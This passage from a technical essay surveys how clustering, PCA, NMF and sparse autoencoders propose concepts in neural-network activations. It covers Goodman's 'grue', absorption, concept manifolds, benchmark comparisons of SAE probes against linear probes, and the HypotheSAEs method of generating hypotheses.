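The argument also applies less directly to networks than to speakers. Researchers can test a protein model's predictions in a laboratory without translating anything inside the model, and they can disable a feature to see whether the predictions get worse. They may then have evidence that a feature matters before they can say what it is about. But the problem of the ketch remains, because if the sentiment neuron is active on a neutral review, it may be detecting sentiment badly or detecting something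 else well. Researchers can compare how well each description predicts the neuron's activation on new texts, though the results may not favour either one.

### Goodman's "grue"

A pattern that fits every observation so far may still be useless for predicting the next one. Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined in 2030 will be blue.

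Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to reject the word, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words a person starts with. He added the word "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

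Goodman preferred "green" because people have long used it to make predictions, a record he called entrenchment. This standard counts against a concept that no one has used before. He did allow a new word to inherit some entrenchment from related, established words, but a feature without a description has no obvious connection to such words.

A network could learn something like "grue" in the packing house. Suppose all its training photographs were taken under the old lamps, and one of its features is active on mottled apples under those lamps but on unmottled apples under any others. On those photographs, nobody could tell this feature from one that detects mottling under any lamps. Holding back a fifth of the photographs for testing wouldn't help, because they were taken under the old lamps too.

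Huh and colleagues suggest that networks prefer simple solutions, which gives some reason to expect such features to be rare. But a solution that is simple for a network may not be simple to state in English, much as "green" isn't simple for a speaker brought up on "grue". The manager could expose this feature with photographs taken under new lamps, if she thought to try them. When she doesn't know what a feature responds to, she doesn't know which change will matter, so she also has to try new orchards, seasons and cameras.

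## How clustering and sparse dictionaries propose candidates

A search without labels still needs some rule for choosing among infinitely many directions. Most methods use the same one: find a dictionary of directions from which the activations can be rebuilt. They differ in how they allow the directions to be combined, and this affects which concepts they can find. (The chess concepts of Schut and colleagues came from a different approach, convex optimisation.)

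Suppose a table *A* holds the activations, with *n* rows, one for each input, and *p* columns, one for each neuron. The method looks for two other tables whose product is close to *A*:

*A* ≈ *ZD*

*D* is the dictionary. It has *m* rows, and each row is a direction made up of *p* numbers. *Z* has *n* rows and *m* columns, and gives the strength of every direction on every input. For a single input with activation *x*, this means

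*x* ≈ *z*₁*v*₁ + *z*₂*v*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*v*ₘ

where *v*₁ to *v*ₘ are the rows of *D* and *z*₁ to *z*ₘ are the input's strengths. As *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out, most unsupervised methods of extracting concepts have this form and differ only in their constraints. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review that covers earlier work, divides them into clustering and matrix factorisation.

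### Clustering

In k-means clustering, each input has a strength of 1 on one direction and 0 on all the others. The activation is therefore replaced by a single row of *D*, which is the centre of its cluster. The algorithm tries to minimise

Σ ‖*x* − *v*(*x*)‖²

where *v*(*x*) is the centre nearest to *x*, the double bars stand for length, and Σ means adding up over all inputs. It starts with *m* provisional centres and assigns each activation to the nearest one. Then it moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

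In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues used k-means to cluster activations from the image classifier Inception-V3. Their method, ACE, works on one category at a time, such as police vans. It divides each of 50 photographs three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, because a small segment may show a texture and a large one a whole object. ACE runs each of the 7,250 segments through the network separately, sorts their activations at a late layer into 25 clusters, and keeps the 40 segments nearest each centre.

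People could usually see what the segments in a cluster had in common. Thirty participants picked the image that didn't belong in each set of six. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. When they described a cluster in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

A few clusters made no sense to the researchers. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that these clusters may be mistakes by ACE, or that the network may represent things as similar when people don't see them as similar. Someone looking for unfamiliar concepts hopes to find the second kind of cluster, but can't distinguish it from the first using the clustering alone. ACE also returned separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, which people would probably regard as one concept.

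### Matrix factorisation

Principal component analysis (PCA) allows any strengths, including negative ones, but requires the directions to be perpendicular and of length 1. It first subtracts the average activation from every input. Then it takes as *v*₁ the direction along which the activations vary most, as *v*₂ the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to *v*₁, and so on. The variance along a direction *v* is

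*v*ᵀ*Cv*

where *C* is the covariance table and ᵀ means that *v* is written as a row. The entry of *C* for two neurons is the average product of their activations, after subtracting each neuron's mean. For any given number of directions, PCA rebuilds the activations with the smallest possible squared error.

Many layers replace every negative number with zero. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that when PCA rebuilds an activation from such a layer, the result can contain negative numbers, which the layer cannot produce. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) prevents this by requiring every number in *A*, *Z* and *D* to be zero or more, so its directions can only add to an activation, never cancel part of it. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) places NMF between k-means, which uses one direction per input, and PCA,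 which generally uses all of them. NMF rebuilds activations less accurately than PCA, but people find its concepts easier to interpret.

### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows how PCA can miss an obvious pattern. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations all have length 1. A third of them point at 0 degrees, a third at 120 degrees and a third at 240 degrees:

*v*₁ = (1, 0), *v*₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), *v*₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

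Both neurons have an average of 0. The variance of the first neuron is (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/2, and that of the second is (0 + 3/4 + 3/4)/3 = 1/2. The average product of the two is (0 − √3/4 + √3/4)/3 = 0. The variance along a direction at any angle θ is therefore

(cos²θ)/2 + (sin²θ)/2 = 1/2

Since the variance is the same in every direction, PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary. Any two perpendicular axes rebuild the inputs exactly, but no such pair lines up with the three groups. If the axes are at 0 and 90 degrees, an input at 120 degrees gets strengths of −0.5 and 0.87. With only one axis, PCA loses half the variance.

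A dictionary containing *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ rebuilds every input exactly, using one entry at strength 1. K-means with three clusters would find the same three points. The two methods differ when patterns occur together. An input containing the first two patterns has the activation *v*₁ + *v*₂ = (1/2, √3/2), which points at 60 degrees. K-means would need a fourth centre for it, while the dictionary can add two of its existing entries.

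The same activation also equals −*v*₃, so if strengths could be negative, it could equally be a negative amount of the third pattern. This is one reason to rule out negative strengths. An input that contained all three patterns equally would have the activation (0, 0), the same as an input with none. The dictionary therefore works only if few patterns are present at once.

*Toy Models of Superposition* reports that small artificial networks arrange their features in regular shapes, such as pentagons and tetrahedra, but notes that this may partly be a peculiarity of small models. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that features in toy networks operating at full capacity form groups called tight frames. The three directions above are a tight frame because together they are spread equally in all directions of the plane. If a tight frame's features are equally common and equally strong, and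 only one is active at a time, PCA cannot separate them.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE usually has more directions than the layer has neurons, but uses only a few of them for each input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the version that Bricken and colleagues used as two steps. The first computes the strengths and the second rebuilds the activation:

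*z* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *z*₁*v*₁ + … + *z*ₘ*v*ₘ + *b*

Here *b* is a learned list of *p* numbers that serves as a zero point for the activations. *E* has a row of *p* learned weights for each feature, so *E*(*x* − *b*) gives one weighted sum per feature. The list *c* adds a learned offset to each sum, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The rebuilt activation is *x̂*. Training adjusts all these numbers, including the directions, to minimise the average of

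‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the sum of the strengths, and λ sets its weight. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

The penalty also makes the strengths too low. If one feature points exactly along an activation of length *a*, its best strength *z* minimises (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which gives *z* = *a* − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature that should have a strength of 1 gets 0.9.

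Gao and colleagues avoid this by using a TopK rule, which keeps the *k* largest sums and sets the others to zero:

*z* = TopK(*E*(*x* − *b*))

Training then minimises only the reconstruction error, and the researchers choose directly how many features can be active.

They trained an SAE of this kind with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. In some of their tests, as many as 90% of a large SAE's features stopped activating altogether during training, but two changes to the training method brought this down to 7%. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the rebuilt ones, GPT-4's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of its computing power, so even 16 million features left out much of what GPT-4 was using.

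A small reconstruction error would not be enough either, because an SAE could achieve one without teaching us anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with only one feature active at a time, by having a separate feature for every possible activation.

### What each method assumes about the shape of a concept

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every SAE finds some kinds of concepts and obscures others. They work out which activations can make a feature active, and from this, what shape a concept must have for one feature to match it. The other methods have similar limits.

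| Method | Concepts it suits | Concepts it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Compact groups around a centre | Concepts that occur together or vary in strength |
| PCA | Perpendicular directions with high variance | Rare concepts, and concepts at other angles |
| NMF | Parts that add to an activation | Concepts marked by a fall in activation |
| SAE with ReLU | Groups that a straight boundary can cut off | Groups that no straight boundary can cut off |
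| SAE with TopK | Groups at separate angles that need equally many features | Groups that need more than *k* features |

To test the limits of SAEs, Hindupur and colleagues first made clusters of points in a plane, some close to the origin and others far away. A straight line could separate a distant cluster from the rest, but not a nearby one. They measured how well a feature matched a cluster with the F1 score, which is 1 if the feature is active on every point in the cluster and nowhere else. The SAE with ReLU scored 1 on a distant cluster but never more than 0.5 on a nearby one. Even the best possible feature may therefore match a concept poorly if the concept can't be separated from the others in this way.

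The second test used five clusters in a space of 128 dimensions. Points varied in 6 dimensions in the simplest cluster and in 126 dimensions in the most complex. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU SAEs could activate more features for the more complex clusters, and did well on nearly all of them.

Hindupur and colleagues designed another SAE, SpaDE, to handle both problems. It learns a set of points and activates the features whose points are close to the input, with strengths that add up to 1. SpaDE scored 1 on both the nearby and the distant clusters. Some of its features perfectly matched parts of speech in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar. Others perfectly matched a few of the ten categories in a set of photographs, including French horns and gas pumps.

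Each of these tests used concepts that exclude one another, which favours SpaDE. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that methods based on points cannot separate concepts that occur together. If sentences mention both a day and a temperature, each point stands for a combination such as a cold Monday, and none stands for Monday alone. In their tests on activations from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while more common SAEs explained 84% to 96%. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of fitting the method to the data, and don't claim it is the best SAE for every purpose.

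Sparsity causes a different problem, called absorption, when one concept is a special case of another. Suppose an SAE has one feature for tennis and another for tennis rackets. On a photograph of a racket, it can activate one feature instead of two if the racket feature also represents tennis. The tennis feature then responds to tennis except when there is a racket. An investigator who saw only the tennis feature's activations might mistake this gap for the boundary of an unfamiliar concept.

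In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such general and specific pairs in six kinds of SAE trained on image models. They also found a softer form of absorption, in which the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. Most of the hierarchies they found had only two levels.

One group in the results combined swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. The images have little in common, but the network had learned from pictures with English captions, and the word "pool" connects all three. Someone who saw only the images could easily have missed the shared word and thought the group represented a concept that people lack.

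### Concepts that form a curve

Many concepts, such as age or temperature, vary continuously. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that differed mainly in one such quantity, for example "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with the temperature varied. The activations for days of the week formed a circle, and those for years formed a helix. Such curved, low-dimensional structures are called manifolds. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

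The three directions from the earlier example can rebuild any point on a circle, with at most two active at a time. If the seven days are evenly spaced and Sunday is at 0 degrees, Monday is at about 51 degrees. It has a strength of 1.07 on the first direction and 0.90 on the second. The three directions together represent the week, but neither of the two active for Monday represents Monday on its own.

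Bhalla and colleagues say that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) captures a manifold when a small, fixed group of features rebuilds all of it. An SAE can also shatter a manifold, using separate features for separate stretches. In the intermediate case, which they call dilution, many overlapping features cover the same manifold and no small group of them can rebuild all of it.

The first test used artificial data, with 48 manifolds such as circles, spheres and helices in a space of 128 dimensions. Each input combined four of them. TopK SAEs with 512 features captured the manifolds best when *k* was about 4, the number of manifolds in each input. In a real network nobody knows how many manifolds an input combines, so researchers can't use that number to choose *k*.

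Researchers trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, most of them with 32,768 or 65,536 features. On average, rebuilding a manifold took far more features than it had dimensions, which put the SAEs in the diluted range. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some features that tracked the last digit and others that indicated the decade. Someone inspecting a last-digit feature might find texts about 1874, 1934 and 2004 and look in vain for a historical connection between them. An unknown continuous concept could be just as hard to notice, because each feature would show only part of it. Different training runs may also divide the same curve in different ways.

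Researchers can look for features that belong together by recording which are active on each input. Bhalla and colleagues set *s*ᵢ to 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit a model borrowed from the physics of magnets:

P(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

P(*s*) is the probability of a whole pattern of active and inactive features, and the first sum runs over all pairs of features. *h*ᵢ accounts for how common feature *i* is. *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if features *i* and *j* tend to be active together, after allowing for the other features, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Large values of either sign suggest that two features belong to the same manifold, since features for different stretches of a curve are seldom active together.

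This recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one the researchers hadn't looked for, which encodes how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is, though scientists already have that concept. The evidence for the grouping itself is limited. Bhalla and colleagues compared it with other measures on only nine features from three manifolds, and describe such grouping as an unreliable workaround until better methods exist.

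### Cutting thousands of candidates to a shortlist

Nobody can inspect 16 million features, or even 32,768, so the candidates have to be filtered. The easiest criterion to apply is frequency. ACE keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half the photographs, and keeps some less widespread clusters if they are large enough. This removes, for example, a cluster of many grass patches from a single photograph of a police van. But the same rule would discard a rare but important concept. If one apple in a thousand has the mottling, only about ten apples in a sample of ten thousand will show it.

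A second way is to rank candidates by their effect on the network's output. ACE uses the TCAV score, which Yeh and colleagues define as the fraction of images in a category for which a tiny step in the concept's direction raises the category's score:

TCAV = (number of images with ∇*f* · *v* > 0) / (number of images)

Here *f* is the network's score for the category, ∇*f* lists how fast that score changes with each neuron's activation, and *v* is the concept's direction. If a small step along *v* raises the score for 83 of 100 images of police vans, the TCAV score is 0.83. Researchers compare this with the scores of directions obtained from random images. The measure counts a tiny increase the same as a large one, so a high score shows only that the effect is consistent.

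On 1,000 test images, the five concepts that ACE ranked highest were enough to restore about 80% of the classifier's original accuracy. Removing those five made the classifier get wrong more than 80% of the images it had got right. For basketball, the top concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48.

Some clusters made no sense to the researchers, but none of these ranked among the top five for any of the 100 categories they studied. This is some evidence that the classifier didn't rely heavily on concepts people would find strange. But people had chosen the categories it learned, and a model trained to predict something people cannot see might rely more on such concepts.

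The third way is to rank features by how well they predict a label or an outcome. Gao and colleagues did this for 61 tasks with yes-or-no labels. For each feature, they fitted two numbers, *w* and *a*, to predict the probability of a yes from the feature's value *z* alone:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*wz* + *a*))

They scored each feature by the average of −log *q* on inputs labelled yes and −log(1 − *q*) on inputs labelled no, and picked the feature with the lowest score. They wanted to check whether the SAE had learned concepts they already expected, such as sentiment, but the label can also be an outcome whose cause nobody knows.

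The packing-house manager would not learn about the mottling from a probe for rot. But if she ranked the SAE's features by how well they predict rot, she might find one for the mottling. She could then look at the photographs on which that feature is strongest to see what the apples have in common.

She would also have to allow for luck. If she tested 32,768 features that had nothing to do with rot, about 328 would still pass a test that an unrelated feature passes 1% of the time. She should therefore check the best candidates on apples she didn't use for the ranking.

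## Whether sparse dictionaries find concepts better than they use them

Without the SAE, the packing-house manager would not have learned about the mottling. Once she knows what it looks like, she can label a few hundred photographs by hand and fit an ordinary probe instead of using the SAE. Several results from 2025 suggest that the probe would work better for her. Researchers disagree about whether those results also count against using SAEs for discovery.

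### Tests with the concept given in advance

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on text, such as telling whether a named athlete played basketball and telling whether a headline had run on the front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, and took the activation at the last token (a word or piece of a word). Ordinary probes used this activation directly, while the SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples.

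With many SAEs to choose from, one may score best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated a practitioner who tries every method on one set of examples, keeps the best, and scores it on another set. They did this with five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and again with SAE probes added. The score was the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

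Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no average advantage when the training data were poor, whether the training set had as few as two examples, one answer was much rarer than the other, or up to half the labels were flipped. The probes also tended to do worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One feature, which a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

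In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering as well as detection. Steering means changing a model's activations so that its answers express a chosen concept. They used two Gemma models and 500 concepts per task, and had another language model write texts with and without each concept. A language model then gave each steered answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the final score zero.

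For getting a model to express a concept, asking it to include the concept worked best, followed by further training on examples. For detecting a concept, simple directions did best, such as the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive in either task. The concepts came from existing descriptions of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it.

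Those descriptions may have been part of the problem. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used supervision to select and label the features, SAEs performed nearly as well on the same benchmark as LoRA, a form of further training that needs little compute. But supervision requires examples of the concept, so it doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know what she is looking for.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes for a task with practical stakes, detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some of which contained new jailbreaks (text added to get a model to drop its safeguards). A linear probe was almost perfect even on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training set. About 20 features together could,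 but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

In 2025 the team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research lower priority "for the moment". It cited these results, known defects such as absorption, and the work of Kantamneni and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but they didn't call them useless.

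They also acknowledged that the model might have no basic concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find. A commenter on their post suggested imagining that the model instead has a concept of "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with the human one. An SAE that recovered this concept correctly would still score worse than a probe fitted to human labels. The commenter proposed testing how well features predict the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. The objection applies to all the detection tests above, because they are scored against human labels, so a machine concept scores lower for being unlike ours.

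### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

In a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Peng and colleagues reply that the method received the concept as an input in all these tests. They argue that SAEs have succeeded on tasks where the concept was the output.

Researchers have offered reasons to expect sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to be better at finding concepts than at using them. An activation rebuilt by an SAE cannot contain more information than the original, so an SAE probe starts at a disadvantage. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train language models to follow instructions. Errors matter less in discovery. A feature that misses half the headlines expressing surprise is a poor detector, but it can still give a researcher the idea of looking at surprise. She can then label all the headlines for surprise without using the feature again.

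One of their examples comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who used a close relative of the SAE to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, so the model had apparently planned the rhyme before it began the second. Experiments that altered the activations supported this. An investigator using probes would have had to guess in advance that "rabbit" was a concept to test for.

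Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after the results were known, and part of Kantamneni and colleagues' study fits it badly. That study also used SAE features to look for unknown faults in datasets. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a feature active mainly on punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. But an ordinary probe could have led to the same discovery. When the researchers ran one over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation.

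The SAE came first in that case, and Kantamneni and colleagues agree that it has an advantage in theory, because a dictionary can separate several independent patterns that an ordinary probe would blend into one direction. But the comparison needs care. In another of their tests, SAE probes that used features from every token in a text won 19.6% of 60 tasks, and the share fell to 8.7% after the researchers gave ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens too.

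### Hypotheses about headlines, reviews and speeches

The most detailed evidence that sparse dictionaries can discover concepts comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025), by the same five researchers who wrote the position paper. It introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that searches texts for concepts that predict an outcome, such as how many clicks a headline gets.

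An OpenAI model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text as a whole. The researchers train a TopK SAE with roughly a thousand features on these embeddings. They then choose the features that predict the outcome by minimising

(1/*N*)‖*y* − *Zβ*‖² + λ(|*β*₁| + … + |*β*ₘ|)

*y* lists the outcomes of the *N* texts, *Z* holds the feature strengths, and *β* gives each feature a weight. A larger λ forces more weights to exactly zero, so the researchers adjust λ until only 20 features have nonzero weights. For yes-or-no outcomes, they replace the squared error with the usual classification loss.

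GPT-4o reads ten texts on which a feature is strong and ten on which it is weak, and describes how the two groups differ. It writes three descriptions of each feature this way. GPT-4o-mini checks each description against 200 more texts, and the researchers keep the one that matches the feature best. A description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" then becomes a hypothesis about clicks.

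The final test uses the descriptions without the features. GPT-4o-mini marks which held-out texts fit each description, and a regression on all 20 sets of marks shows which sets still predict the outcome. Movva and colleagues count a hypothesis as significant only if its *p*-value is below 0.0025 (0.05/20), because they test 20 at once.

They used three datasets. The first came from the news site Upworthy, which had randomly shown readers one of two headlines for the same article. The task was to predict which headline got the higher click rate, and they trained on 8,800 pairs and held out 4,400. The second dataset was Yelp restaurant reviews with star ratings, with 200,000 for training. The third was speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07, labelled by party, with 114,000 for training.

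The method was compared with three others. BERTopic clusters the embeddings and has a language model name the clusters. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its neurons. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses directly. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and the table shows how many held on new texts.

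| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The findings are all in ordinary words. Headlines attracted more clicks if they mentioned surprise or an embarrassing situation, and fewer if they asked the reader a question or mentioned environmental issues. Discussing illegal immigration marked a speaker as Republican, and criticising tax breaks for the wealthy marked one as a Democrat. Bad reviews mentioned food poisoning, aggressive staff and dishonest business practices.

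Movva and colleagues report that three researchers rated 30 of the significant hypotheses from the headlines and speeches. By majority vote, 29 were interpretable and 24 helpful. The method also added to an earlier study, which had listed 300 two- and three-word phrases typical of one party or the other. Of 100 new hypotheses about the speeches, 33 were significant, and 28 of those still predicted party after allowing for the phrases. For example, the phrase "oil companies" is typical of Democrats, and the corresponding hypothesis adds that the speaker is criticising the companies.

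Someone who follows American politics would recognise most of these. They were unknown only in the sense that the investigators hadn't specified them beforehand, though some of the connections may be new to specialists.

To find out how much the SAE contributed, Movva and colleagues replaced it and kept the rest of the method the same. They tried picking numbers straight from the embeddings, applying PCA first, and training a small network to predict the outcome. The best of these produced 30 significant hypotheses, compared with 45 for the SAE. The descriptions also fitted less well, with an average F1 score of at most 0.64, compared with the SAE's 0.84. So the advantage didn't come only from having a good language model write the descriptions.

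The comparison with asking a language model directly is less convincing. HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs (78% of the variance explained, versus 76%), even though it used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses and HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o. However, HypoGeniC's best hypotheses, such as disappointment with the meal, more or less restated the rating. Movva and colleagues argue that a language model can consider only a few examples at a time, but that limit has loosened since 2024, when both models were released, and a current model might do much better.

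Speed and low cost may be the more durable advantages. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while HypoGeniC took almost ten hours and cost $11.02 on less than a fifth of the data. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* argues that approaches based on language models alone are hard to scale.

Later researchers have extended the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for factors the researcher names, so that a concept isn't chosen merely because it correlates with one of them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the method to find signs of machine-written text. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both the DeepMind post and Kantamneni and colleagues' study, also worked on *Interpretable Embeddings with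 Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses SAEs to compare language models' answers. One of its hypotheses is that Grok-4 asks users for additional context more often than GPT-5 does.

### How much discovery is worth

One of DeepMind's researchers explained that the original hopes for SAEs had been much greater, in an exchange that interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied into the comments on the DeepMind post. People had hoped to use SAEs to find things nobody was looking for, represent them crisply, and ideally break down everything in the activations. The researcher wrote that finding unexpected things "remains promising but is a weaker claim alone", and that the team had tested the other hopes.

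Marks disagreed with the team, arguing that their experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand, he argued, a probe using a few of its features might not handle new kinds of text better than an ordinary probe. He would have preferred a test in which people read the features' descriptions and decide which ones a classifier may use.

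The DeepMind researcher replied that the failure on harmful intent was only one of several reasons. The researcher would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's, but a clear gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. The researcher also thought that most of the interesting applications of SAEs were in discovery, but was unsure whether discovery should be the field's central focus.

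Another member of the team thought SAEs, like clustering, were useful for making partial sense of activations but unlikely to reveal the "true" directions a model uses. This researcher doubted that SAEs generate better hypotheses than techniques that need no access to a model's activations, or that don't require training an SAE first. Marks largely agreed, citing an exercise from his own work in which teams had to discover what was wrong with a model. Searching the model's training data by meaning had proved a good alternative to SAEs. A fair test of discovery would therefore give an SAE, a text search and a current language model the same data and budget, and compare which of their findings hold up on new cases.

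Marks attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems nobody had anticipated. He saw more value in cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model that gives its honest answer and one that gives the answer its user expects may behave identically on all the available data.

### Features that a description fails to capture

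HypotheSAEs can report a concept only if a language model can describe it. Movva and colleagues work out how much a poor description can cost. They measure how well a property *Z* predicts an outcome *Y* between 0 and 1 by its separation, the difference in average outcome between texts with and without it:

*S*(*Z*) = |E[*Y* | *Z* = 1] − E[*Y* | *Z* = 0]|

Let *Z* mean that a feature is active on a text, and *Ẑ* that the text fits the feature's description. Movva and colleagues prove that

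|*S*(*Ẑ*) − *S*(*Z*)| ≤ (1 − *r*) / min(P(*Z* = 0), P(*Ẑ* = 0))

where *r* is the smaller of two fractions: how often the feature is active when the description fits, and how often the description fits when the feature is active. Suppose the feature has a separation of 0.20, *r* is 0.9, and both the feature and the description are absent from 95% of texts. The description's separation can then differ by at most 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, so it is still at least 0.095. If *r* is only 0.5, the limit is about 0.53 and guarantees nothing.

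A feature for a concept without words would have a low *r* under any short description. Even if the feature predicted clicks very well, its description could fail on the held-out headlines, and the method would drop it. Or a loose description might pass, and the researchers would report a familiar concept instead of the unfamiliar one. Fifteen of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs weren't significant, but we can't tell from that count whether the problem was in the features or the descriptions.

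A feature's description can be wrong even when the feature is good. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, although GPT-4o had described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors". GPT-4o's description was wrong even though English has an ordinary word for what the feature detects.

To find candidate concepts that people have no words for, researchers could score each feature and its description separately on new texts, and keep the features that predict much better than any description anyone can write. They would also have to rule out features that a random dictionary could produce. They could then use Laina and colleagues' learnability task to test whether people learn from examples what the descriptions leave out.

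## Whether a decomposition has one right answer

Suppose the packing-house manager retrains her SAE on the same photographs from different random starting weights. If the mottling feature comes back, she has some reason to trust it. If it doesn't, it may have been noise, or more than one dictionary may fit the photographs well. Statisticians call a model identifiable when the data and the assumptions determine a single solution, apart from relabelling such as swapping features 9 and 12. Many decompositions are not identifiable, and an example with four school tests shows why.

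### Rotating the factors

Pupils take tests in vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and geometry. A factor model explains their scores by a few unobserved quantities, called factors:

*x* = *Lf*

Here *x* lists one pupil's four scores, measured from the average, and *f* lists the pupil's two factors. *L* is a table of loadings, which show how much each score rises with each factor. Real models add a separate error for each test, but this doesn't affect the argument.

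Let *R* be any rotation. *R*ᵀ turns everything back by the same angle, so *RR*ᵀ changes nothing, and

*x* = *Lf* = (*LR*)(*R*ᵀ*f*)

The new loadings *LR* and the new factors *R*ᵀ*f* give every pupil the same scores as before. If the old factors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the same is true of the new ones. The table shows the loadings before and after a turn of 45 degrees.

| Test | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | New factor 1 | New factor 2 |
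|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

A pupil with one unit of factor 1 and none of factor 2 scores 0.8 in vocabulary and 0 in arithmetic. The same pupil has 0.71 of the first new factor and −0.71 of the second. Each new factor contributes 0.4 to the vocabulary score, which again makes 0.8, and their contributions to arithmetic cancel.

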